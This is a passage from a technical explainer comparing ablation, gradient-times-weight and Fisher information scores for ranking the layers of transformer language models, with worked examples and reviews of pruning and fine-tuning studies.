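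To score a whole layer, one can add the slopes for its attention and MLP gates or take the slope for a single gate on their combined output. The two results usually differ slightly because closing the attention gate also changes the MLP's input, which closing the single gate does not. Both are first-order estimates of the same ablation score.

### When the signed sum is zero or the same everywhere

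Training moves the weights towards a point where the average gradient on the training data is zero. At such a point, every layer's signed score on that data is also zero, even if removing the layer would ruin the model. Molchanov and colleagues found that, in practice, signed sums over large sets of weights correlated very poorly with the measured effect of removal. A transformer layer has far more weights than the image filters they were scoring.

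Many training runs also penalise large weights. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$, training converges where $g_i = -\lambda w_i$, and the estimated ablation score becomes $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$. The score would then rank the layers only by the size of their weights.

Ma and colleagues argue that the gradient is not zero in practice, because the calibration data differ from the training data. They calibrate on ten 128-token passages from a collection of books. The signed score is then usually not zero either, but it describes how a sublayer should change to suit the new text, which may have little to do with how much the model relies on that sublayer. For example, a negative score for a sublayer's last matrix means that the model would predict these passages better if the sublayer's output were slightly stronger.

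Datta and colleagues report that the signed products average close to zero in every layer of three recent models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. This is weak evidence that a layer's signed score is small, because the score adds up the products for all of the layer's weights. The last layer of Gemma-3-12B has 224 million weights, so an average product of one billionth would give a signed score of 0.22, a large change in loss.

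Normalisation can also make the signed sum zero. It rescales a vector to a standard size, so multiplying the matrix just before it by a constant $c$ doesn't change the loss. The loss's slope with respect to $c$ is therefore zero, and the matrix's signed sum is also zero by the argument above. Tanaka and colleagues describe this for batch normalisation, which is common in image models and rescales each feature using its average and spread over a batch of examples.

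Where a model applies normalisation affects the score. Qwen3 normalises the queries and keys before comparing them, so its query and key matrices have signed sums of zero. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 do this too, and also normalise each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Llama 3 does neither. In Gemma 3, normalisation forces the signed sum to zero for six of the seven large matrices in a layer, all but the MLP matrix that feeds the nonlinear function. The model's design therefore explains part of the near-zero average that Datta and colleagues found in it.

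Placing the gate after the normalisation fixes this. In a small image classifier, Molchanov and colleagues compared the squared gate score with the measured effect of removing each filter. For the first convolution in each block, the rank correlation was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. Computing the score separately for each image raised the correlation from 0.275 to 0.642. This would not help in Gemma 3, where normalisation acts on each token separately and the signed sum is zero for every text.

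In some networks, the signed score is the same for every layer. In a plain chain of layers with ReLU activations and no biases, multiplying all the weights of any one layer by a positive number $c$ multiplies the network's output by $c$. The slope of the loss with respect to $c$ is therefore the same for every layer. Tanaka and colleagues proved a general form of this conservation law, which holds for any set of weights that completely separates the input from the output.

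A transformer layer does not separate them, because the residual stream carries information around it. Its signed score can therefore differ from that of other layers, but a weaker law still applies. Most current models normalise the stream at the entrance to each sublayer and again before the output step. Suppose we multiply the embedding and every sublayer's output by the same $c$. The stream grows by a factor of $c$ at every depth, normalisation cancels the factor, and the predictions stay the same. It follows that

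$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{\text{embedding}}} + \sum_{\text{sublayers}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = 0$$

The estimated ablation scores of the embedding and all the sublayers add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, even if removing any one of these components would make the model worse.

### What absolute values repair, and what they cost

Taking the absolute value of each weight's product before summing stops positive and negative products from cancelling. A query matrix followed by normalisation then gets a positive score, and no conservation law forces the layers to have equal scores.

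Taking absolute values solves the problem of the training minimum only if we do it before averaging over texts. At a minimum, each weight's gradient averages to zero over all the training data, but the average over a small sample of texts differs slightly by chance. If we average first, the score reflects this sampling error, and using four times as many texts would roughly halve it. If we take the absolute value for each text first, the score settles at a positive value that reflects how much the gradient varies between texts.

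One drawback of an absolute score is that it doesn't show whether a component helps or harms the model. Michel and colleagues separately removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, with four making it worse and four improving it.

An absolute score describes a worst case, not the effect of removing the whole layer. If every weight may change by up to 1% in either direction, the most harmful combination of changes raises the loss by about 0.01 times the sum of the absolute products. Similarly, Datta and colleagues prove that the square root of the sum of squared products gives the largest first-order rise in loss when the limit is on the combined size of the relative changes rather than on each one. Removing the layer shrinks all the weights by the same proportion,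 which is only one of these combinations and usually far from the worst.

For attention heads, *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) derives an upper bound on the rise in loss from removing several at once. The bound is the sum of their absolute gate scores plus a second-order term. If the second-order term is small, a low sum of scores is good evidence that the heads are dispensable, but a high sum is weaker evidence that they matter, since their effects might cancel.

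Absolute scores can differ between two models that compute the same thing. Within an attention head, we can rotate the space of value vectors by changing $W_V$ and undo the rotation in $W_O$. Every prediction stays the same, and so does the signed sum for each matrix. But the individual gradient-weight products change, and so does the sum of their absolute values. An absolute score therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights.

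Which of the two approaches did better in tests depended on the model. Ma and colleagues deleted about 20% of LLaMA-7B's weights without retraining. Average accuracy was 56.7% when they took absolute values for each weight and 53.3% when they took them after summing over groups of weights. In ChatGLM-6B, with 10% deleted, summing first did better, with 46.2% against 36.5%. Simply deleting the groups with the smallest weights gave 42.4%. These tests compared heads and neurons, mostly within the same layer, so they are weak evidence about which approach ranks whole layers better.

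Ma and colleagues suspect that scores can't be compared between layers because the products have different typical sizes at different depths. When they ranked all groups in LLaMA-7B together, instead of only within each module, perplexity was slightly worse on Wikipedia text (20.84 instead of 19.09) but slightly better on a second set of texts, so the evidence is weak. Michel and colleagues rescale the head scores within each layer to a common length, which removes the differences needed to rank the layers.

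Kim and colleagues ranked whole layers by the sum of absolute products. The early layers scored as unimportant, but removing them severely reduced performance. Their method, Taylor+, keeps the score but adds a rule that the first four and last two layers must stay, so it relies on prior knowledge about depth where the score is most misleading.

### The most extreme weights

Datta and colleagues study the products for single weights. Their Weight-Adjusted Gradient, or WAG, is

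$$\text{WAG}_i = -\,w_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

This score is a first-order estimate of the change in loss when weight $i$ is set to zero. The researchers computed it for the attention and MLP matrices in the same three models, after training them further on programming, mathematics or common-sense questions. They then set the most extreme weights to zero.

In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights (one in two million) chosen by gradient times weight, or WAG, brought performance close to zero on most of the tests. Zeroing the same number chosen by size alone or gradient alone did much less damage. The researchers also asked Qwen3-4B how much each person gets when Greg and three siblings share $20. After they zeroed the 8,000 weights with the largest absolute WAG, the model just repeated "Greg". It still answered correctly when they chose the 8,000 weights by size or gradient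 instead.

The experiment also tests whether the sign of WAG predicts the direction in which the loss changes. Zeroing the weights with the highest WAG should raise the loss, and zeroing those with the lowest, most negative WAG should reduce it, but both made the models collapse. In the question about Greg, zeroing the weights with the lowest WAG left the model fluent, but it divided the money among three people instead of four. For these weights, a product of large magnitude was a useful guide to the damage regardless of its sign. The straight-line estimate apparently fails when so many sensitive weights are zeroed together.

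Most of the extreme weights lie in the last layers. When Datta and colleagues selected the top two weights per million in Gemma-3-12B, up to 6,665 of them came from the final layer, although these were only about one in 34,000 of that layer's weights. The average size of the products instead peaks in the early to middle layers, with the peak in the middle for programming and mathematics and earlier for common-sense questions. For each task, the peak was at about the same relative depth in all three models.

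These results are compatible because a few extreme values hardly affect an average over millions. Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights whose products all have size 1, and another has one product of size 100 and 999 of size 0.1. The second layer contains the most sensitive weight, but its absolute score is about 200, compared with 1,000 for the first. To rank layers for practical uses, Datta and colleagues reduce the influence of extreme values further by ranking every weight against all the others in the model and averaging the ranks within each layer.

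The early peak for common-sense questions seems to conflict with the low scores that Kim and colleagues found for early layers. The two groups used different models, and Kim and colleagues computed gradients on ten book passages without first training the models on a task. Either difference could change where the absolute score peaks, so a profile from one model and one set of texts may not hold for other models or texts.

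## How is a layer scored by Fisher information?

Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log-probability. Squaring the gradients keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling, as taking absolute values also does.

### One weight, then a layer

Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $y$ after text $x$. The Fisher information of weight $w_i$ is

$$F_i = \overline{\sum_y p(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2}$$

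The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by the model's own probability for it, and the bar averages over texts.

Consider a toy model with one weight and two possible tokens, "yes" and "no". It gives "yes" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The slope of the log-probability is $1-p$ for "yes" and $-p$ for "no". At $p = 0.9$ the slopes are 0.1 and −0.9, so

$$F = 0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

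The value is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, where the prediction is almost certain and a small change in the weight barely affects it.

If a weight changes by a small amount $d$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i d^2$. When several weights change together, the divergence also depends on their interactions, which are described by a matrix whose entries are averages of products of two slopes. For a layer with 200 million weights, that matrix would have $4 \times 10^{16}$ entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal entries, $F_i$, and add them up. This sum is the trace of the layer's Fisher matrix, and it equals the average squared length of the layer's gradient.

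The trace measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to independent random noise of the same small variance $\sigma^2$ added to every weight in the layer. On average, this noise changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \sum_i F_i$, so a layer with twice the trace is twice as sensitive.

### Labels from the model or from the data

The definition averages over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Many researchers instead use the actual next token in the calibration text, which gives the *empirical* Fisher score rather than the *true* one.

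In the toy model, the true score at $p = 0.9$ is 0.09 regardless of the data. The empirical score is also 0.09 if "yes" is the right answer 90% of the time. It falls to 0.01 if "yes" is always right and rises to 0.41 if "yes" is right only half the time. The empirical score therefore depends on both how sensitive the predictions are and how wrong they are.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the name "empirical Fisher" is misleading. The labels in the data are not samples from the model's predictions, so using more of them does not generally bring the empirical score closer to the true one. The two converge only if the model can represent the real distribution and has seen enough data for its size. A model can be accurate without meeting these conditions. In the paper's logistic regression examples,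 the models with a false assumption classified at least 85% of cases correctly, while the model with correct assumptions classified 73% correctly. The empirical score can also be zero when the true one is not, as in least-squares regression when the model fits every training example exactly.

The criticism mainly concerns training algorithms that use Fisher information to choose each step, and some of it applies only partly to layer scores. A language model cannot predict every next token of ordinary text, so its empirical score will not fall to zero. Calibration texts unlike the training data are a more realistic problem because the model makes larger errors on them. These errors tend to increase the gradients of all the layers together, so they may affect the ranking of the layers less than the scores themselves.

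Calculating the true score exactly takes a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, which can mean more than 100,000 gradients for each prediction. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one token from the model's predictions and using it as the label gives an unbiased estimate with the same amount of computation as the empirical score. Even so, *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) describes the empirical score as the standard choice for measuring the importance of parameters.

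The name a paper gives its Fisher score does not reliably show which version it uses. Hua, Hsu and colleagues call their method "True Fisher" in *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (2022), but they take the labels from the data. They use "true" to mean that each weight has its own score, whereas an earlier method gave all the weights in a matrix row the same score. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) also uses the data's labels for what it calls the diagonal Fisher.

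How the Fisher score is computed has had a modest effect in tests on small image classifiers. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained classifiers on five tasks in turn, using Fisher scores to penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks depended on. On the harder of two benchmarks, final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact true score, 83.8% with one sampled label per image and 83.3% with the empirical score, compared with 69.5% without any penalty. The gap between the exact and empirical versions is about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs were independent, which is weak evidence that the exact score is better.

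### Square first, then average

The squaring has to come before the averaging. For any set of gradients $g$, the two orders differ by the variance:

$$\overline{g^2} = \bar{g}^{\,2} + \text{variance of } g$$

The average gradient is exactly zero when the labels are drawn from the model. In the toy model it is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. Squaring the average would therefore score every weight zero, and all the information is in the gradient's variance. The average gradient is also zero at a minimum of the training loss when the labels come from the data.

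In practice the mistake is usually partial. Software for training neural networks normally returns one gradient for a whole batch of examples, and van de Ven found that popular continual-learning libraries square that. As a calculation in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) implies, the square of an average over $b$ random examples has an expected value of $\bar g^{\,2}$ plus the variance divided by $b$. This can change the order of two weights:

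| Weight | Average gradient | Variance | Average square | Expected square of a 128-example average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.042 |

The first weight has the higher Fisher score, but the batched calculation ranks the second higher. The same source gives a correction that uses two batches. With 128 examples in each, the correction subtracts about 1.13 times the second batch's gradient from the first's and squares the difference. The result is, on average, proportional to the empirical score.

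If the average gradients are close to zero, batching divides every score by about the same number, which doesn't change the ranking. This may be why the batched version did as well as the ordinary empirical one in van de Ven's tests, at 83.4%, after the strength of the penalty was adjusted. Li and colleagues replaced the empirical Fisher score with the running average of squared batch gradients kept by Adam, a common training algorithm. It performed about as well in six settings, including merging models and removing weights.

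For a language model, there is also the question of what counts as one example. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient for the text is the sum of the token gradients $g_t$. Treating the text as the unit gives

$$\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)^2 = \sum_t g_t^2 + \sum_{s \neq t} g_s g_t$$

while treating each token as a unit gives only the first sum on the right. When the labels come from the model, the cross terms average to zero and the two units agree, by the same reasoning that Li and colleagues apply to batches of examples. With labels from the data, the cross terms can dominate. Suppose that, in a 100-token text, one weight has a gradient of 0.1 at every token, and another has gradients that alternate between 0.2 and −0.2. Counted by token, the scores are 1 and 4. Counted by text, they are 100 and 0. An empirical score for whole texts thus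 favours layers whose gradients point the same way throughout a text.

### From sensitivity to an estimate of removal

Fisher information describes small changes, but it can also provide an estimate of the damage from removal. The starting point is the Taylor expansion used for the gradient-times-weight score. At a minimum of the loss, the first-order terms are zero and the second-order terms are the largest that remain. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, built a pruning method on those terms. They also assumed that the weights do not interact and that the loss is close to quadratic, which leaves

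$$L(\text{group at zero}) - L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\, w_i^2$$

Here $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative for weight $i$, also called the curvature. Le Cun and colleagues calculated the curvatures with an extra backward pass. Fisher information can replace them, because for a single label

$$-\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial w^2} = \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial w^2}$$

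If the labels follow the model's probabilities, averaging the last term means multiplying it by $p$ and summing over the vocabulary. That gives the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. The sum is always 1, so its derivative is zero, and the average curvature equals the Fisher information. The removal estimate becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\, w_i^2$$

This is the *weighted* Fisher score. It assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, so that the first-order terms vanish, and that its probabilities match the data, so that $F$ can stand in for the curvature.

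Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, derive the estimate this way for networks that predict where people look in an image. They also give a second derivation that needs neither condition, measuring damage by the KL divergence between the original and the pruned model's predictions. That divergence is zero before pruning and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero even if training stopped early, and its curvature is exactly the true Fisher information. The result estimates how much the predictions change, not how much worse they get. To compute it, they substitute the data's labels, so the estimate again depends partly on how well the model matches the data.

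The same reasoning applies to a gate on the output of a sublayer or layer. Let $g_n$ be the slope of the loss on text $n$ with respect to the gate. The estimate for closing the gate is half the mean square, $\tfrac{1}{2}\overline{g_n^2}$. For a sublayer, $g_n$ is also the signed sum of gradient times weight over the last matrix, so squaring it includes the interactions between weights that the weighted sum leaves out. If a matrix has two weights, with products of 0.3 and 0.2 on some text, the gate estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)^2 = 0.125$ and the weighted sum is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.065$. If the products are 0.3 and −0.3, the gate estimate is zero but the weighted sum is 0.09. With millions of weights, the interactions can far outweigh the individual terms.

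Researchers have mostly tested these estimates on parts smaller than a layer. Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights from a network for reading handwritten digits, which had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The predicted rise in error matched the real one until they had deleted about 800, or 30%. After that the prediction was too low, which they attributed to interactions between weights and to the loss no longer being quadratic. Both problems should be worse when a whole layer is removed at once. Still, based on charts of the same scores, they removed the second-to-last layer of an earlier, larger version of the network. The squared error on test images rose by 50%, but the share of misread digits fell slightly.

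Theis and colleagues removed groups of image features without retraining and found that half the mean square did about as well as an earlier score based on absolute gradients. Adding the first-order term back made the results worse.

### Weighted score or plain trace

Some methods leave out the squared weights and use the trace $\sum_i F_i$. A serious drawback of the trace as a measure of a layer's role is that it can change when the model's behaviour does not.

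In an attention sublayer, we can double every entry of the value matrix and halve every entry of the output matrix without changing any prediction. This halves the gradients of the value matrix and doubles those of the output matrix. If both matrices had a Fisher trace of 1, the traces become 0.25 and 4, so their total rises from 2 to 4.25. With a factor of 10 instead of 2, the total would be 100.01. Rescaling a single layer this way could move it to the top of the ranking. If normalisation directly follows a matrix, doubling that matrix alone also leaves predictions unchanged, and it divides the matrix's trace by four.

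The weighted score avoids this problem because each weight grows by the factor by which its gradient shrinks. It does change when we rotate the space of value vectors and undo the rotation in the output matrix, as the absolute gradient-times-weight score does. The gate score is unaffected by either operation:

| Score | After rescaling two matrices | After rotating the value vectors |
|---|---|---|
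| Trace, $\sum F_i$ | changes | same |
| Weighted, $\tfrac12\sum F_i w_i^2$ | same | changes |
| Gate, $\tfrac12\overline{g_n^2}$ | same | same |

Extreme rescaling is unlikely in trained models, because the usual penalty on large weights pushes paired matrices towards similar sizes. But weights can still differ in size between layers, so differences between the layers' traces partly reflect the scale of their weights.

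The trace is a sensible score for some purposes, such as rounding weights to fewer digits, which adds errors whose size may have little to do with the size of each weight. If an altered weight $\hat w_i$ replaces $w_i$, the estimated damage is proportional to $F_i(w_i - \hat w_i)^2$. Deleting the weight sets $\hat w_i = 0$, which makes the estimate proportional to $F_i w_i^2$. Hua and colleagues minimised the sum of $F_i(w_i - \hat w_i)^2$ when they replaced the matrices of BERT, an older language model, with smaller ones, cutting it from 109.5 to 66.5 million parameters. Before any retraining, the smaller model's average score on seven language tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.1 when they weighted the errors by a first-order gradient score, 42.9 when they used no weights, and 84.1 for the full model.

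### Three rankings from the same numbers

Even when computed from the same gate derivatives, the signed, absolute and Fisher scores can disagree completely. Here are three invented layers scored on four texts:

| Layer | Gate derivative on each text | Signed estimate of removal | Mean absolute value | Half the mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
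| B | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −1.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.155 |

The signed estimate is the negative of the average derivative, and it ranks the layers A, C, B. The mean absolute derivative ranks them B, A, C. The Fisher score, which is half the mean squared derivative, ranks them B, C, A. This is the reverse of the signed order, so the rank correlation between the two is −1.

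Layer A helps by the same small amount on every text, so its mean square comes entirely from its average. Layer B helps on two texts and hurts on the other two. Its average is zero, so its mean square is all variance. Layer C matters mostly on the last text, which supplies about 98% of its mean square but only 79% of its mean absolute value. Squaring gives more influence to rare, large derivatives, so a Fisher score depends more than a mean absolute value does on whether the calibration data include a text that produces one.

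None of the three columns is the ablation score, and adding the first-order and second-order estimates to approximate it is hard to justify here. Fisher information can stand in for the curvature if the model's probabilities match the data, but then the average derivative should be near zero, and for A and C it is not. The sums are also almost tied, at 0.48 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.505 for C, and they produce a fourth ranking.

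### Deleting layers by gradient size

*GradMAP* applies this family of scores to whole layers, using 128 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. For each passage, it sums the token losses and runs one backward pass. A layer's score is the sum of the gradient lengths for its weight matrices and other parameter groups, averaged over the passages. *GradMAP* deletes the layer with the lowest score, then repeats the procedure on the smaller model.

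This score is strictly a sum of gradient norms, although the paper presents it as a direct estimate of a layer's Fisher information. The labels come from the data and each gradient is computed for a whole passage, so the relevant Fisher quantity would be an empirical Fisher score for texts. That score would square the norms, which the method does not do. The two scores can therefore rank a pair of layers differently, for the same reason that A and C change order in the table: A has the higher mean absolute value and C has the higher mean square.

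A further difficulty is the step from sensitivity to damage. The paper argues that layers with more Fisher information are more crucial for accurate predictions. There is a bound that seems to support this. If $w$ is the list of all the weights in a layer and $F$ is its full Fisher matrix, the second-order estimate of the damage from setting them to zero satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^{\top} F\, w \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i w_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i F_i\Big)$$

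The limit on the estimated damage therefore depends on both the trace and the size of the weights, which differs from layer to layer. Suppose one layer has a trace of 1 and squared weights that sum to 100, and another has a trace of 4 and squared weights that sum to 16. The limits, each half the product of the two numbers, are 50 and 32, so the layer with the smaller trace has the higher limit. Ranking by the limits would also be unreliable, since the actual damage may be far below them. Ranking layers by the trace or by gradient norms therefore has to be justified by experiments.

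The experiments are fairly encouraging. The table gives average accuracy on seven common-sense tests after deleting about a quarter of the layers. The comparison methods are Song and colleagues' greedy ablation and ShortGPT, which deletes layers that barely change the direction of the vector passing through them. In these experiments, ShortGPT rescores the layers after each deletion.

| Model | Intact | Greedy ablation | ShortGPT | Gradient norms | Gradient norms plus correction |
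|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.8% | 56.0% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.3% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 66.9% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 55.9% | 58.1% |

The last column adds a separate correction, which trains one small matrix to undo the largest shift in average output among the remaining layers. The fair comparison for the score is in the column before it, where the advantage over greedy ablation is 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The advantage was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B on a different set of 12 tests, where gradient norms scored 48.7% and greedy ablation 37.6%. On Llama-2-13B, gradient norms gave a slightly worse perplexity than greedy ablation, 19.39 against 18.83.

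Speed is the clearer benefit, because each deletion takes one round of gradients, while greedy ablation has to test every remaining layer. For Llama-2-7B, choosing the layers took about two minutes instead of 13. The choice of calibration text mattered little. Across five sources, average accuracy varied by less than 0.7 points in each of the two models tested.

Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 56.1% with rescoring, but 50.1% when the researchers scored the layers only once and deleted all the lowest-ranked ones together. The lower figure is well below what greedy ablation achieved. These results do not show that gradient norms are better than the weighted or gate versions of the Fisher score, because none of the competing methods in the main comparison uses gradients.

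## Do the scores rank the layers of a real model alike?

No published study appears to rank every layer of a pretrained language model by all three scores (ablation, gradient times weight and Fisher information). Most comparisons cover two scores, and most use the gradient norm, which leaves out the weights, instead of gradient times weight. Their results suggest that the scores agree moderately about which regions of a model matter and much less about which individual layers do.

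### The nearest thing to a three-way comparison

Zhang and colleagues used all three scores in *ADEPT*, but only to choose the four least important of the 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Score | Layers chosen |
|---|---|
| Ablation | 22, 23, 25, 27 |
| Gradient times weight, accumulated over the layer | 23, 24, 25, 27 |
| Fisher | 23, 24, 25, 26 |

All the chosen layers lie between layers 22 and 27, so the scores agree that the most dispensable layers are near the end of this model. Ablation and gradient times weight share three of their four layers. Two random choices of four layers out of 28 would share three or more only about once in 200 tries.

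The agreement about single layers is less impressive. The three pairs of scores have three, three and two of their four layers in common, an average of 2.67. Two random choices of four from the six layers between 22 and 27 would also share 2.67 on average. The result could therefore arise because all three scores fall with depth, even if their rankings within the last few layers were unrelated.

The choice made little practical difference, as the enlarged models typically differed by less than two percentage points after training. But the comparison covers only the bottom of each ranking, so the scores might still differ on which layers matter most.

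The sign of the gradient-times-weight score is also a problem. To score parts of a layer, Zhang and colleagues average the signed products and treat parts with higher averages as more important. But the first-order estimate of the damage from removing a part is the negative of the signed sum, so their formula should rank parts in the opposite order to ablation. If they also scored whole layers this way, the overlap with ablation must have some other cause.

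### Gradient norms and ablation in 17 models

Abbes and colleagues made the largest comparison, testing 17 models on ten tasks that included programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. Ten of the models were transformers from the Qwen3 and Llama families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The other seven were mostly state-space models such as Mamba, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens.

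Their gradient score is the length of the loss gradient over all the weights in a layer (the gradient norm), computed for each text and then averaged. They compare this score with ablation and with plasticity, which is how much each layer changes in fine-tuning. They measure plasticity using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them.

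They also tested four other scores. Resnorm is a norm of projected residuals, and the activation norm is based on the size of a layer's activations. ShapLoRA uses a score inspired by Shapley values to decide where to put LoRA matrices, and TELL-TALE eliminates layers that a task does not need. These are the average rank correlations in the transformers:

| Score | With ablation | With plasticity |
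|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | +0.47 | −0.66 |
| Resnorm | +0.46 | −0.89 |
| ShapLoRA | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| TELL-TALE | −0.32 | +0.65 |
| Activation norm | −0.35 | +0.84 |

For two unrelated orders of $n$ layers, the coefficient is typically about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ away from zero, which is 0.19 for 28 layers. A correlation of 0.47 is well above that, so gradient norms carry some information about ablation. But it is too weak for one score to replace the other. In the earlier five-layer example, the two methods disagreed about which layer to delete even with a correlation of 0.6.

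The gradient norm is more closely related to plasticity, and the relation is negative, so layers with large gradients tend to change least in fine-tuning. This can happen because the gradient at the start of fine-tuning does not determine how far the weights eventually move, even though training follows the gradient.

Also surprisingly, the TELL-TALE and ablation rankings are negatively correlated, even though both scores are about removing layers. Scores with similar aims can evidently disagree as much as scores with different aims.

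### Differences between tasks

A useful score for a particular ability should change when the task changes. To test this, Abbes and colleagues treated a model's layer scores on each task as a vector and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tasks. For the gradient norm, even the least similar pair scored between 0.959 and 0.989 in the nine transformers tested. They conclude that gradient norms mostly reflect the model's original training data rather than the task.

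However, the ablation scores were sometimes just as similar across tasks. In Qwen3-0.6B, the lowest cosine similarity between tasks was 0.999 for ablation and 0.980 for the gradient norm. Layer 0 accounts for 89% of the total ablation score in that model, which keeps the cosine similarity high whatever the other layers' scores are. For example, the made-up profiles (100, 1, 2) and (100, 2, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, even though the last two layers swap ranks. A rank correlation between tasks would be a better test.

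Llama-3.2-1B gives clearer evidence that the gradient norm can miss differences between tasks. Its lowest similarity between tasks was 0.989 for the gradient norm but 0.800 for ablation, so removing a layer had noticeably different effects on different tasks.

The researchers also used the rankings to choose which layers to train. They fine-tuned either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked layers, about a sixth of the model each time. Training the layers with the largest gradient norms worked better than training those with the smallest on five of seven tasks in Qwen3-8B and four of seven in Llama-3.1-8B. When the ranking was random, the top layers did better on four tasks in each model, so the gradient norm was little or no better than chance for choosing which layers to train.

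Different scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same task. On long documents, training the top-ranked layers worked better in nine of ten transformers when the researchers ranked layers by plasticity, but in only two when they used ablation. On a reading-comprehension test, it worked better in three with plasticity and nine with ablation. Most of the differences in performance were small, so these counts are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

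### Fisher scores, ablation and cosine similarity

Abbes and colleagues also computed Fisher scores, and report results for two transformers, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, and two Mamba models of similar size. In the transformers, removing layers with higher Fisher scores tends to do more damage, and those layers tend to change less in fine-tuning. In the Mamba models, removing layers with higher scores also tends to do more damage, but those layers don't tend to change less in fine-tuning.

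They treat the Fisher result only as supporting evidence, partly because the Fisher score depends on the scale of the weights. The result also largely repeats their finding for the gradient norm, because the Fisher score averages the gradient's squared length and the gradient norm score averages its length. If each layer's gradient had the same length on every text, the two scores would rank the layers identically.

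The Fisher score is much more closely related to the cosine score, which measures how far a layer turns the vectors that pass through it. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, compared the two in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They computed empirical Fisher scores from correct responses to mathematics and programming problems, treating each whole response as one example. The rank correlation between Fisher scores and input–output similarity ranged from −0.76 to −0.91, which means a correlation of 0.76 to 0.91 with the cosine score, since that score is one minus the similarity.

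This is strong evidence, although the published significance levels overstate it for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Those levels match a model with 32 layers, but Llama-3.2-1B has 16. Its correlation for mathematics, −0.82, would still arise by chance only about once in 10,000 tries if the 16 layers were independent. Neighbouring layers often have similar scores, so the real probability is probably higher.

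Pang and colleagues also prove that a layer's Fisher score is at least $A_l(1-s_l)$, where $s_l$ is its input–output similarity. The number $A_l$ depends on the size of the layer's weights and on how sensitive the task is to the layer's output, among other things. It can differ from layer to layer, so the bound alone does not guarantee that the two scores rank the layers similarly.

They did not remove any layers, and their comparison of Fisher scores with the cosine score does not show how Fisher scores relate to ablation. If Fisher and cosine scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, and cosine and ablation scores had one of 0.5, the correlation between Fisher and ablation scores could be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.88. Inferring ablation results from cosine scores is particularly weak because Hinostroza and colleagues found that cosine similarity is an unreliable guide to the accuracy lost by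 removing a layer.

### Layers that matter and layers that change

Abbes and colleagues found that a transformer's more plastic layers tend to be less necessary. The table gives the rank correlation between ablation and plasticity, averaged over tasks. It also shows the value without layer 0, and the value when the researchers fine-tuned all the original weights instead of using LoRA.

| Model | Layers | Correlation | Without layer 0 | Full fine-tuning |
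|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | +0.07 | +0.10 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
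| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | +0.01 | +0.05 | not tested |

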